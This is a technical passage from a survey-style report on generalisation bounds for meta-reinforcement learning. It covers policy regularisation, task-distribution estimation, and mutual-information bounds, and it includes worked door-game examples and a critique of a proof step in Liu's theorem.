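Picking the best policy on the sample is not stable. In the one-opening game, suppose doors 4 and 7 tie for the most prizes and training picks door 4. If one task with the prize behind door 4 were removed from the sample, training would pick door 7 instead. The return in a task with the prize behind door 4 would then drop from 1 to 0, so $\beta = 1$ for any $n$.

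The remedy is policy regularisation, which penalises policies that put most of their probability on one action. After each history, the designer subtracts $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a \pi(a \mid \text{history})^2$ from the return. This penalty is $\lambda/2$ for a definite choice and $\lambda/20$ for an even spread over ten doors. In the one-opening game with $\lambda = 1$, the best policy opens each door with a probability equal to that door's share of the training prizes. Removing one task changes each of these probabilities by at most $1/n$, so $\beta$ is at most $1/n$. With five training tasks, the expected gap falls from 0.26 to 0.18.

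The penalty can also lower the average reward. If the prize were behind door 4 in 60% of tasks and behind door 7 in the rest, a policy that opened the doors in those proportions would average 0.52, while one that always opened door 4 would average 0.60.

The general proof estimates one quantity in two ways. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best regularised policy on all $n$ tasks and $\pi'$ the best one after one task is removed. Let $d$ be the distance between them, and $\Delta$ the amount by which $\pi'$ falls short of $\hat\pi$ on the full sample.

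- *From below.* The regularised objective has quadratic growth, meaning that a policy at distance $d$ from the best one loses at least $\frac{\lambda}{2}d^2$. So $\Delta \ge \frac{\lambda}{2}d^2$.
- *From above.* On the remaining tasks $\pi'$ does at least as well as $\hat\pi$, so its shortfall must come from the missing task, which has weight $1/n$. If moving a distance $d$ changes the return in one task by at most $Ld$, then $\Delta \le Ld/n$.

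Together these give $d \le 2L/(\lambda n)$, so the return in any task changes by at most $2L^2/(\lambda n)$.

Quadratic growth is the hard part to prove. In supervised learning it usually follows from convexity, but a return is not a concave function of the policy, because the probability of a trajectory includes the product of the policy's action probabilities at successive steps. Tamar and colleagues instead use mirror descent, an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Shani, Efroni and Mannor had shown that in regularised MDPs, each step's improvement limits how the distance to any comparison policy can change. Tamar and colleagues take the starting policy as the comparison and add up these inequalities over more and more steps. In the limit, only the total improvement and the final distance from the start remain. Mirror descent is needed only for the proof, so the designer can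 find the best regularised policy another way.

When an episode has several steps, the two estimates of $\Delta$ weight histories differently. The lower one uses how often each history occurs across all the training tasks, and the upper one uses how often it occurs in the missing task. Tamar and colleagues therefore assume a constant $D$ such that, under any policy, no history is more than $D$ times as likely in one task as in another. With rewards between 0 and 1, they find that with probability at least $1-\delta$

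$$\text{regret} \le 2\lambda H + \frac{2\kappa}{\lambda n} + \left(\frac{4\kappa}{\lambda} + 3H\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad \kappa = 2D^2H^2|\mathcal{A}|.$$

The penalty adds the term $2\lambda H$ to the bound. A larger $\lambda$ increases this term and decreases the terms that contain $\kappa$. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the bound shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$.

Whether this is useful depends on the size of $D$. If a single observation can be $q$ times as likely in one task as in another, a history of $H$ observations can be $q^H$ times as likely. For example, if the agent checks the ten doors with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, one reading can be nine times as likely in one task as in another. If the agent can check the same door ten times, $D$ is $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. If it could check each door only once, any two tasks would differ in only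 two readings, and $D$ would be 81. In the original game $D$ is infinite, because door 4 is never empty in one task and always empty in the other nine.

A little noise in every transition makes $D$ finite, but rarely small. Suppose that in the three-state example, a random state and reward replace the usual outcome 10% of the time. Then $q$ can still be 55, and $D$ can reach 500 million over five steps.

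Even with $D = 1$, when the tasks produce identical histories, the bound requires about 6 billion tasks in that example, compared with 34 million from the rough count of policies. It requires fewer tasks than that count only from eight steps on. The requirement also grows with the fourth power of $D$, so if $D$ reaches $q^H$ and $q$ is above about 1.9, it grows faster with $H$ than the requirement from counting policies.

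There is a better result for a finite set of possible tasks. A large sample then contains each task many times, so the histories of a missing copy remain common in the rest of the sample. This replaces $D$ by $1/P_{\min}$, where $P_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest task. Apart from terms that shrink exponentially with $n$,

$$\text{regret} \le 2\lambda H + \sqrt{\frac{H^2}{2n\delta} + \frac{24H^3|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta\lambda n P_{\min}}}.$$

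With $\lambda = n^{-1/3}$, this shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$. The formula does not explicitly contain a term exponential in $H$, but $P_{\min} = 2^{-H}$ in the binary-string problem, so the exponential growth remains there, as the lower bound requires.

### Estimating the task distribution

Rimon and colleagues regularise the task distribution instead of the policy. They estimate the distribution from the training tasks and then find the Bayes-optimal policy for the estimate. Let $f$ be the true distribution and $\hat f$ the estimate. Switching between them changes any policy's expected return by at most $B$ times their total variation. The planner may overrate its own policy by that amount and underrate the truly optimal one by the same amount, so

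$$\text{regret} \le 2B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(f, \hat f).$$

Rimon and colleagues prove this with a constant twice as large.

For a finite set of tasks, each task's probability can be estimated by its share of the sample. The regret is then at most of order $B\sqrt{|\mathcal{M}|/n}$, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of possible tasks, and rare tasks no longer weaken the bound. Planning with these estimates means choosing the policy with the best training return, so the result covers ordinary training without regularisation. The improvement over the previous bound therefore comes from a better proof.

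The arguments so far give these requirements for the ten doors. The last row already uses the fact that the total return is at most 1.

| Argument | Training tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Direct count of the doors a sample can miss | 31 |
| Error in the estimated task distribution | 2,100 |
| Number of policies | 5,300 |
| Policy regularisation with a finite set of tasks | 6.5 billion |

When tasks vary continuously, a new task almost never coincides with one from training, and sample shares are no longer a sensible estimate. Suppose that $d$ numbers describe each task, such as the coordinates of a goal, and that the designer knows them for every training task. Kernel density estimation puts a small normal distribution of width $w$ around each training task $x_i$ and averages them:

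$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{N}(x;\, x_i,\, w^2 I).$$

If $w$ is large, the estimate blurs real differences. If it is small, the estimate has a spike at each training task and little in between. At any point, the error is at most of order

$$w^\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n w^d}}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how smooth the true density is, and it equals 1 if the density changes at a limited rate. The factor $w^d$ is there because a region of width $w$ in $d$ dimensions contains only about $nw^d$ training tasks. The two terms balance at $w = (\ln n/n)^{1/(2\alpha+d)}$. With that width, and with probability at least $1 - 1/n$,

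$$\text{regret} \le 2HVC_d\left(\frac{\ln n}{n}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+d}},$$

where $V$ is the volume of the space of tasks and $C_d$ depends on the dimension and the smoothness of the density.

The horizon now enters only as a factor of $H$, but the number of dimensions sits in the exponent. With $\alpha = 1$ and without the constants, this is the $n$ that brings the last factor down to 0.1:

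| Numbers that describe a task, $d$ | Training tasks, $n$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 120,000 |
| 5 | 190 million |
| 10 | 3 × 10¹³ |

The constants greatly increase the number of tasks needed. For $d = 1$ and $V = 1$, $C_d$ is at least 32, and the full bound falls to a tenth of the highest return only after more than 6 billion tasks.

Even a problem that looks small has a large $d$ if it has no structure. The three-state example has 30 transition and reward probabilities. Even ignoring constants, the rate gives about $10^{34}$ tasks, compared with 34 million from counting policies. Density estimation is better than counting policies when episodes are long and few things vary between tasks.

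The rate does not strictly cover the half-circle, even though a single angle describes each task. The theorem needs a density without jumps, and a uniform density drops to zero at both ends of the arc. At those points the estimate approaches half the true value as the sample grows. The total variation still goes to zero, so the general inequality implies that the regret does too.

### Why unseen doors need some probability

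In an earlier section, adding one imaginary task per door repaired the learned rule for the ten doors. The inequality for $\hat f$ accounts for only part of that repair. If five training tasks cover four doors, one of them twice, the sample shares are 0.4 for one door, 0.2 for each of three others and 0 for the remaining six. The total variation distance from the true distribution is then 0.6. A rule that keeps reopening the four familiar doors also has a regret of 0.6.

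With one imaginary task per door, the estimates become 3/15 for one door, 2/15 for three and 1/15 for the other six. The total variation falls to 0.2, so the regret bound is 0.4, although the actual regret is zero.

Adding a thousandth of an imaginary task per door would work just as well. The total variation would still be about 0.6, and the bound would guarantee nothing. But after four misses, Bayes' rule would give each of the six remaining doors a probability of 1/6, and the agent would go on to try them all. The rule works once no possible door has probability zero, even if the estimate is very inaccurate. A bound based on total variation does not reflect this because it measures only how much probability is in the wrong place.

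The policy penalty would not have the same effect, because the regularised objective, like the ordinary one, does not determine what the agent does after four misses at the familiar doors.

Smoothing depends on knowing which tasks are possible. Someone who adds imaginary tasks for all ten doors must know that there are ten. A kernel spreads probability to tasks near each training task, which makes sense for goals on an arc but less sense for door numbers, since a prize behind door 4 in training does not make door 5 more likely than door 9.

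### Fewer dimensions, or separate parts

Many tasks have long descriptions but differ in only a few ways. For these, Rimon and colleagues first apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the training tasks vary most. They keep $d'$ of the $d$ directions, estimate the density there and map the result back to full descriptions. The regret is then at most

$$2HV'C_{d'}\left(\frac{\ln n}{n}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+d'}} + 2H^2C_g\sqrt{e_n + \varepsilon(d-d')}.$$

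Here $V'$ is the volume of the smaller space, and $\alpha$ now describes the density in that space. $C_g$ limits how fast transitions and rewards change with the description. $e_n$ is the error from running PCA on a finite sample, and it shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. $\varepsilon$ is the largest variance in any discarded direction.

The exponent now contains only the smaller dimension, but more training tasks do not reduce the $\varepsilon$ term. Suppose $H = 10$, $C_g = 1$, and PCA keeps two of ten directions, with a variance of 0.0001 in each of the other eight. The $\varepsilon$ term alone is then about 5.7, while the highest possible return is 10. The factor $H^2$ arises because a small error in the description can change what happens at every step, and each change can affect all later rewards. Even a small difference in reward can matter, because a history-dependent policy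 may respond to it by acting quite differently.

PCA also finds only flat subspaces. For goals on a half-circle of radius 1, keeping only the horizontal coordinate discards a variance of 0.095 in the vertical direction. PCA would therefore need both coordinates, although one angle is enough to identify each goal. In their experiments, Rimon and colleagues instead use a neural network to find the low-dimensional description.

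Some tasks have many dimensions because they consist of several independent parts. Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024), in *MAMBA*, estimate the distribution of each part separately. With $k$ parts of $d$ dimensions each, their bound is $k$ times the bound for one part, so the exponent depends on $d$ rather than $kd$. With ten one-dimensional parts, a total error of 0.1 requires an error of 0.01 in each part. By the same rough calculation, this takes about 17 million tasks, compared with 3 × 10¹³ for estimating all ten dimensions together.

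MAMBA learns a model that predicts one step ahead, whereas VariBAD's decoder has to predict the whole trial. In one test, the agent had to find a goal in each of several rooms in turn. On 1,000 new tasks, VariBAD's average return was 159 with three rooms, 88 with four and 1 with five. MAMBA's was 156, 137 and 113. The two agents differ in other ways too, but VariBAD itself did better with four and five rooms when its decoder had to reconstruct only ten nearby transitions. The comparison supports the idea of treating the parts separately. It does not test how the regret depends on $n$, because the number of training tasks did not vary.

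Assuming a particular shape for the distribution also avoids the exponential growth. A mean and a covariance matrix for ten parameters contain only 65 different numbers. In *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025), an agent meets tasks one after another and begins with a fixed prior. After the first few tasks, it estimates a mean and a covariance from its experience, widens the covariance, and uses the result as its prior for the next task. An estimate from a few tasks can easily be too narrow and nearly rule out the next one, so the widening serves much the same purpose as the imaginary doors. The theory measures regret against an agent that uses the same posterior-sampling method with the true prior, but posterior sampling can itself fall well short of Bayes-optimal behaviour, as the half-circle example showed.

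### Experiments with imagined tasks

In 2022, Rimon and colleagues tested density estimation by adding it to VariBAD, and called the result VariBAD Dream. The method uses the encoder's output at the end of an episode, when the agent has gathered the most information about the task, as a description of that task. It fits a kernel density estimate to these descriptions, samples new ones to define imagined tasks, and uses the decoder to generate their rewards. The policy then trains on both real and imagined tasks. Of the 16 environments running in parallel, 4 were imagined when there were 20 real tasks, and 6 when there were 30.

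These experiments used the half-circle, with 50 new tasks for testing and 15 training runs for each setting. The original VariBAD experiments drew new tasks throughout training, but here both versions trained on one fixed sample. The middle column of the table gives the average size of the largest stretch of the arc without a training goal when goals are placed uniformly at random.

| Training tasks | Largest stretch without a goal | Result on new tasks |
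|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% of the arc | Both versions generalised poorly |
| 20 | 17% | Higher return with imagined tasks |
| 30 | 13% | Higher return with imagined tasks |
| 40 | 10% | Plain VariBAD was already near-optimal |

Imagined tasks thus helped only in the middle of the range, and Rimon and colleagues call the advantage modest. Ten tasks were probably too few to train a good decoder, and the imagined tasks cannot be better than the decoder that produces them.

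Forty tasks is also far fewer than the 9,000 given by the rate without its constants, or the billions given by the full bound. The theorem has to hold for every smooth distribution and every way rewards can depend on the task. A neural network that has learned to walk along the arc will also pass the goals in the gaps, so it doesn't need an accurate density estimate. The theorem does not cover VariBAD Dream, because the descriptions change during training and the policy is only approximately optimal for the estimate.

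The method used to generate imagined tasks affects performance. Rimon and colleagues also tried mixup, which takes a random weighted average of the training tasks' descriptions, and it did worse than density estimation with both 20 and 30 training tasks. They suspect this is because the goals lie on an arc, and an average of several points on an arc falls inside it, where the real distribution has no goals.

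Another group later found a similar pattern. In *Dream to Adapt*, Wen, Peng and colleagues (2023) simulated a car merging onto a highway, with tasks that differ in traffic speed and in how the car behind reacts. Their agent, MetaDreamer, builds on PEARL and also trains on imagined tasks that lie between the real ones. With eight real and eight imagined tasks, it clearly outperformed PEARL with the same eight real tasks. With 16 real tasks, the advantage was less obvious. Each setting had only three runs, and MetaDreamer also has a different encoder and a model with some built-in physics. A version that added only imagined data for the eight real tasks performed about as well as PEARL on 16, so the new tasks may not account for the whole gain.

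Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, found a common fault in earlier methods of this kind. When they fed data from an imagined task back into the encoder, the resulting description often differed greatly from the one used to generate the data, so the policy was not training on the intended task. Their method penalises this mismatch. However, they tested it on tasks outside the training distribution, so their results don't show how many tasks are needed within it.

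Fewer papers measure the effect of $n$ directly. *Meta Reinforcement Learning for Fast Spectrum Sharing in Vehicular Networks* (2023) trained agents to share radio channels between vehicles, using sets of 72, 243 and 432 tasks that combined different values of five factors. The test tasks came from the same distribution. Agents trained on more tasks adapted faster to a new one, and those trained on only 72 had not converged after 100 episodes. A few hundred tasks made a clear difference in this five-factor problem, for which the density-estimation rate requires 190 million tasks, although convergence is a weaker standard than a near-optimal return.

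## Bounds from how much the rule depends on its training tasks

If training would have produced the same adaptation rule from any sample of tasks, the rule is in effect fixed in advance, so its expected gap is zero. An expected gap can arise only from the rule's dependence on its sample. Mutual information measures this dependence and bounds the expected gap without requiring a count of policies or an estimate of the task distribution. The bound again assumes that new tasks come from the training distribution.

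### Deriving the bound

The derivation treats each training MDP as one data point, and the return after adaptation, $J(\theta, M)$, as the score of $\theta$ on that point. Meta-learning then has the same form as ordinary learning from independent samples, for which Xu and Raginsky proved the bound. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly treats independently sampled instances of an environment as data points, but for agents without meta-learning.

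Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and write $\Delta = J_n(\theta) - J_p(\theta)$ for the gap.

1. *Remove the dependence.* Pair the learned $\theta$ with $n$ fresh tasks instead of the ones it was trained on. The average score on fresh tasks is right on average, so $\Delta$ now has mean zero. It is also an average of $n$ independent scores, and Hoeffding's lemma gives $\mathbb{E}_{\text{fresh}}[e^{\lambda\Delta}] \le e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$ for every number $\lambda$.
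2. *Put it back.* The real pairing of $\theta$ with its own training tasks differs from the fresh pairing only in the dependence between them. The KL divergence between the two pairings is therefore the mutual information $I(\theta; M_{1:n})$. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality limits how much an average can change when one distribution replaces another:
$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta] \le I(\theta; M_{1:n}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{fresh}}\left[e^{\lambda\Delta}\right] \le I(\theta; M_{1:n}) + \frac{\lambda^2}{8n}.$$
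3. *Choose $\lambda$.* Dividing by $\lambda$ and setting $\lambda = \sqrt{8n\,I(\theta; M_{1:n})}$ gives the smallest right-hand side. Repeating the argument with a negative $\lambda$ gives the same limit on $-\Delta$.

The result is

$$\left|\mathbb{E}\left[J_n(\theta) - J_p(\theta)\right]\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(\theta; M_{1:n})}{2n}}.$$

If returns range from 0 to $B$, the right side is multiplied by $B$. The inequality has the same form as Jose and Simeone's bound for logs that are split into an adaptation part and a scoring part.

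The expectation is over training samples as well as new tasks, so unlike the high-probability bounds in the previous section, this bound can be small even when a minority of training samples give large gaps.

### The ten doors

For the rule that tries only the doors that had prizes in training, with ten openings, the meta-parameter $\theta$ is a set of doors. There are $2^{10}$ such sets, so $\theta$ can contain at most $10 \ln 2 \approx 6.93$ nats of information about the training tasks. The bound is 0.83 for 5 tasks, 0.42 for 20 and 0.29 for 40. The true gaps are 0.59, 0.12 and 0.015, so the bound holds each time, but it gets looser relative to the true gap as the number of tasks grows.

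The bound is loose partly because it uses the largest possible amount of information. The training tasks determine the set of doors, so the exact information is the entropy of that set. This is 6.36 nats for 5 tasks, 3.67 for 20 and 0.77 for 40. It falls because most large samples cover all ten doors and so give the same rule. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) calls a learning algorithm stable when this mutual information is below a chosen limit. This requirement is weaker than the stability of the previous section, which had to hold for every sample and every removed task.

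Jose and Simeone tighten the bound further by applying the argument to one task at a time:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}\left[J_n(\theta) - J_p(\theta)\right]\right| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\frac{I(\theta; M_i)}{2}}.$$

In the door game, if $\theta$ contains $k$ doors, we learn from $\theta$ only that the first training task had its prize behind one of them. The information $\theta$ gives about that task is therefore the average of $\ln(10/k)$, which is 0.91 nats for 5 training tasks and 0.016 nats for 40.

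| Training tasks | True gap | Bound from $10\ln 2$ | Bound from exact information | Bound from one task at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.29 | 0.098 | 0.088 |

To guarantee an expected gap of at most 0.1, the count of sets requires 347 tasks and the one-task version requires 38, while 22 are actually enough. Without shift, the expected suboptimality is no larger than the expected gap, so these numbers of tasks also keep it to at most 0.1. Both bounds are much closer to the truth than the thousands of tasks required by most arguments in the previous section, although they hold only on average. Calculating the exact information for the last two columns also requires the probability of every door, which a designer rarely knows, while the count of sets requires only the number of doors.

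With one opening and five training tasks, the most-frequent-door rule has ten possible values, so it can contain at most ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats of information about those tasks. This gives a bound of 0.48 on the gap. The actual gap is 0.26, all of it hindsight gain.

### Information that does no harm

A meta-parameter can contain information that has no effect on returns. For example, an agent might store the full list of its training tasks. In the ten-door game, this list contains $n \ln 10$ nats, so the bound is $\sqrt{(\ln 10)/2} \approx 1.07$ for every $n$. But the agent might use the list only to choose which door to try first, then try the others until it finds the prize. With ten openings, it earns 1 in every task, so its generalisation gap is zero.

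The derivation uses $\theta$ only through the scores $J(\theta, M)$, so we can fix this by replacing $\theta$ with the list of its expected returns in all possible tasks and measuring how much information that list contains about the training tasks. For the agent that eliminates doors, every entry is 1 whatever the training sample was, so the information and the bound are both zero. Nobody can compute the list for a large problem, but the example shows that a large $I(\theta; M_{1:n})$ does not prove overfitting.

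A more basic problem is that real-valued weights can make the mutual information infinite. This happens when training is deterministic and the tasks vary continuously, because the weights can then encode the training tasks to unlimited precision. Suppose one normally distributed number describes each task, and $\theta$ is the average of the $n$ training numbers. Then $\theta$ contains infinite information about the whole sample but only $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{n}{n-1}$ about any one task, because it also depends on the other tasks' numbers. With 100 tasks, the bound based on one-task information is 0.05.

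Rezazadeh, Jose and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Mutual Information-Based Generalization Bound for Meta Learning*, avoid infinite values in another way. They imagine drawing $2n$ tasks and selecting $n$ of them at random for training, then measure how much $\theta$ reveals about the selection to someone who already knows all $2n$ tasks. This information is finite because the number of possible selections is finite. A third remedy is to add noise during training, which limits how precisely the weights can store information.

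### Liu's theorem and its extra term

Liu first published generalisation bounds for meta-reinforcement learning in October 2025, under an earlier title, and revised the paper in 2026. Theorem 3 of the revised version also covers distribution shift, through a divergence term that is zero here. Without shift it reads

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_n(\theta) - J_p(\theta)\right] \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(\theta, \phi_{1:n}; M_{1:n})}{n}}.$$

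The information now includes what the adapted policies $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ reveal about the training tasks. By the chain rule for mutual information, the right side is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(\theta; M_{1:n})}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(\phi_i; M_i \mid \theta)}\right].$$

The first square root is the task-level bound with a larger constant. The second depends on how much information each adapted policy contains about its own task, given $\theta$. It is an average over tasks, so it does not go to zero as the number of tasks grows.

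The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the highest possible return in an endless episode with rewards between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 1$, the setting of the door games, it is infinite and the bound is useless. In an episode of $H$ steps the highest possible return is

$$B = \frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma},$$

which approaches $H$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, this is 9.6 instead of 100. If the total reward has a lower limit, as in the door games, $B$ can be lower still. Hoeffding's lemma also allows a constant four times smaller inside the square root, which halves the bound. With both changes the extra term becomes

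$$B\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(\phi_i; M_i \mid \theta)}.$$

Liu interprets the extra term as a "residual bias" that prevents meta-reinforcement learning from being perfectly unbiased, even with infinitely many training tasks and no shift. On this reading, a small value means that the policy has learned to earn reward instead of memorising details of its task. If this interpretation were right, the term would be an important limit on what any amount of meta-training could achieve.

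### A test with two doors

The following test is a calculation original to this report. A prize lies behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The agent may look behind one door without affecting its score, and then opens one door for a score. Its rule, fixed before any training, is to look behind door 1, then open that door if the prize is there and door 2 if not.

The return after adaptation is 1 in every task, so the training return and the expected return on a new task are both 1, and the gap is 0. Because the rule is fixed, $I(\theta; M_{1:n})$ is also 0, and the task-level bound is correctly 0. But the adapted policy always opens the prize door, so it identifies the task, and $I(\phi_i; M_i \mid \theta) = \ln 2$. The extra term is $\sqrt{(\ln 2)/2} \approx 0.59$ with Hoeffding's constant, and 1.18 with the printed one. This term stays the same for any number of training tasks,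 even though there is no bias to bound.

The 0.59 comes from a step in Liu's proof, in appendix D.1. Like the derivation above, the proof compares the real pairing with a fresh one, but it pairs fresh tasks with both $\theta$ and the adapted policies, so each fresh task gets a policy that the rule adapted to some other task. In the two-door game, such a policy opens the correct door half the time and earns 0.5. The proof then equates this return with $J_p(\theta)$, the return of a policy adapted to the new task itself, which is 1 in this game.

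The argument actually bounds the difference between a policy's return in the task it was adapted to and its return in an unrelated task. That difference is 0.5 here, so the bound of 0.59 is reasonably tight. The next table repeats the calculation with more doors and enough free looks to locate the prize, and the gap is 0 in every row.

| Doors | Return in own task | Return in an unrelated task | Difference | Extra term |
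|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.07 |

Useful adaptation therefore raises the extra term along with the return. An agent that ignored its free look and always opened door 1 would have an extra term of 0 and earn 0.5. If the look were right only 80% of the time, an agent that followed it would earn 0.8, its policy would reveal 0.19 nats about the task, and the term would be 0.31. No policy in the two-door game can earn 1 without revealing all $\ln 2$ nats, so training an agent to keep the term small would train it not to adapt.

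*Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning* makes the same substitution in an earlier proof for supervised learning in which each task's data are used for both adaptation and scoring. A within-task term has a purpose in that setting because a predictor may fit noise in the data on which it is then scored. In Liu's Theorem 3, the score is the expected return over new episodes, so there is no such noise to fit.

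The inequality in Theorem 3 is true without shift, despite the faulty step in its proof. The pair $(\theta, \phi_{1:n})$ contains at least as much information about the tasks as $\theta$ alone, so the right side is never smaller than the task-level bound, which limits the gap in both directions. The argument requires only that the agent adapts in the training tasks by the same procedure, and with the same amount of experience, as in a new task. Theorem 3 is then valid but never tighter than the version without the extra term.

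The extra term is needed when training gives the agent practice that a new task will not allow. Suppose the designer scores the training policies after the free look, but removes the look in new tasks, where the agent opens door 1. The training return is 1 and the new-task return is 0.5. The fixed rule still has $I(\theta; M_{1:n}) = 0$, so the task-level formula would wrongly give a bound of 0. The extra term is 0.59, which is large enough to cover the difference of 0.5. More generally, Liu's proof works if the agent does at least as well in a new task as a policy adapted to an unrelated task.

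The distinction also matters for methods that try to reduce this kind of information. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) estimates how well one can tell which training level an agent is playing from its internal representation of its history. The estimate is the entropy of the levels plus the average log-probability that a predictor assigns to the true level. The paper's hypothesis is that keeping this quantity low prevents the agent from overfitting to individual levels. That may well be true where levels differ in irrelevant details, like the decorations in the earlier kitchen example. But after its free look, an agent in the two-door game has to remember where the prize is, so its representation identifies the task.

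### Noise in gradient-based meta-learning

Liu's Theorem 6 applies the bound to a version of MAML that adds normally distributed noise to every gradient step. The outer steps have size $\alpha$ and noise variance $\kappa^2$ in each weight, and the inner steps have size $\beta$ and noise variance $\nu^2$. Each outer step averages the gradient over a batch of training tasks. The step sizes and noise levels may change during training.

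To see why noise limits information, consider an update of a single weight. The gradient step carries information about the training tasks, and the noise hides some of it. If the step has standard deviation $\alpha s$, the update reveals at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\alpha^2 s^2}{\kappa^2}\right)$$

nats. When the step and the noise are equally large, this is 0.35 nats. When the noise is ten times as large, it is 0.005. As the noise goes to zero the limit goes to infinity, which is the problem with deterministic training again.

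The proof extends this to all weights and all updates. The final parameters contain no more information about the training tasks than the sequence of updates that produced them, so the total is at most the sum of the information in each update, given the parameters just before it. For a single update, that information is the entropy of the noisy step minus the entropy of the noise alone. A normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given covariance, so the covariance of the gradients is enough to bound this difference.

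With $N_{\text{out}}$ outer updates, $N_{\text{in}}$ inner steps before each, and $d$ weights, the bound without shift is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_n(\theta) - J_p(\theta)\right] \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{E}_{\text{out}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{in}}}{n}},$$

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{out}} = \sum_{u=1}^{N_{\text{out}}}\mathbb{E}\ln\det\left(I_d + \frac{\alpha_u^2}{\kappa_u^2}\Sigma_u\right), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{in}} = \sum_{u=1}^{N_{\text{out}}}\sum_{t=1}^{N_{\text{in}}}\mathbb{E}\ln\det\left(I_{nd} + \frac{\beta_{u,t}^2}{\nu_{u,t}^2}\Lambda_{u,t}\right).$$

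Here $\Sigma_u$ is the covariance of the outer gradient, and $\Lambda_{u,t}$ is the covariance of a single vector containing the inner gradients of all $n$ tasks. The determinants add up the one-weight formula over all independent directions. Earlier analyses assumed that gradients never exceed a fixed size. Liu uses covariances instead because policy gradients are often unbounded.

The inner noise must be independent for each task. In the proof, the same noise vector appears for every task. A shared vector would not be enough, because subtracting one task's update from another's would cancel the noise and reveal the exact difference between their gradients.

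Suppose there are 10 weights, 100 training tasks and 1,000 outer updates, each using one task and following one inner step. Suppose also that the step and the noise are equally large in every direction. Each outer update then adds $10 \ln 2$ to $\mathcal{E}_{\text{out}}$, for a total of about 6,900. Each inner step adds $10 \ln 2$ to $\mathcal{E}_{\text{in}}$ for every task, for a total of about 693,000. For returns between 0 and 1, with Hoeffding's constant, the bound is $\sqrt{(\mathcal{E}_{\text{out}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{in}})/(4n)} \approx 42$, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1.

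Adding tasks reduces only the outer term. With 10,000 tasks, that term alone would give 0.42 instead of 4.2. The inner term would still give 42, because its growth in proportion to $n$ cancels the division by $n$.

The two-door test suggests that the inner term should be unnecessary here, and it is. In MAML, every inner loop restarts from the current $\theta$. Earlier inner steps affect later training only through $\theta$, so the information in the final $\theta$ is at most the sum over the outer updates, which is $\mathcal{E}_{\text{out}}/2$. The task-level bound then gives

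$$\left|\mathbb{E}\left[J_n(\theta) - J_p(\theta)\right]\right| \le B\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{E}_{\text{out}}}{4n}}.$$

This does not require adding noise to the inner loop, where the agent adapts. Like the two-door test, it is an original calculation.

The result for 100 tasks, 4.2, is still useless. One reason is that the sum counts the same information again at every update. In the example it allows for about 3,500 nats, but if the tasks are ten-door games, 100 of them contain only 230 nats in total. Three changes to the training would lower the number:

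- *More noise.* To bring the bound down to 0.1, the noise would have to be 50 times as large as the gradient step, which would make learning very slow.
- *Larger batches.* If every update averaged over all 100 tasks, the gradient's covariance would fall to about a hundredth, and the bound to 0.5.
- *Smaller steps later on.* Suppose the step size at update $u$ is $1/u$, the noise variance is also $1/u$, and the gradients have unit variance. Then $\mathcal{E}_{\text{out}} = 10\ln 1001 \approx 69$, and the bound is 0.42.

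*Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning* obtains the same pattern for supervised tasks. The limit on the information grows with the logarithm of the number of updates when step sizes fall like $1/u$, and in proportion to the number of updates when step sizes are fixed. Falling step sizes give a smaller bound because the rule learns very little from the training tasks in late updates, which is also their drawback. By the thousandth update in the example, the noise is about 32 times as large as the gradient step.

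### Measured gaps in supervised learning

Liu's paper contains no experiments, so the nearest evidence comes from supervised learning. *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning* tests a related bound on a noisy version of MAML that uses some of each task's examples for adaptation and the rest for scoring. The bound uses gradient incoherence instead of a covariance. Gradient incoherence is the squared difference between the gradient on all of a batch's examples and the gradient on the adaptation examples alone. If the two gradients are similar, the scoring examples have little separate influence on the update.

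One experiment estimates the centres of clusters of points in a plane, with 20,000 training tasks. The other uses Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and each task is to tell five characters apart. The table gives results with eight examples for adaptation and eight for scoring (per character in Omniglot). The last column gives an alternative bound that uses the size of the gradients instead of their incoherence. All the numbers are differences in loss. For scale, random guessing on Omniglot gives a loss of about 1.6.

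| Problem | Outer updates | Measured gap | Incoherence bound | Gradient-size bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster centres | 20 | 0.070 | 0.25 | 6.0 |
| Cluster centres | 180 | 0.158 | 0.74 | 14.0 |
| Omniglot | 200 | 0.019 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Omniglot | 1,800 | 0.017 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

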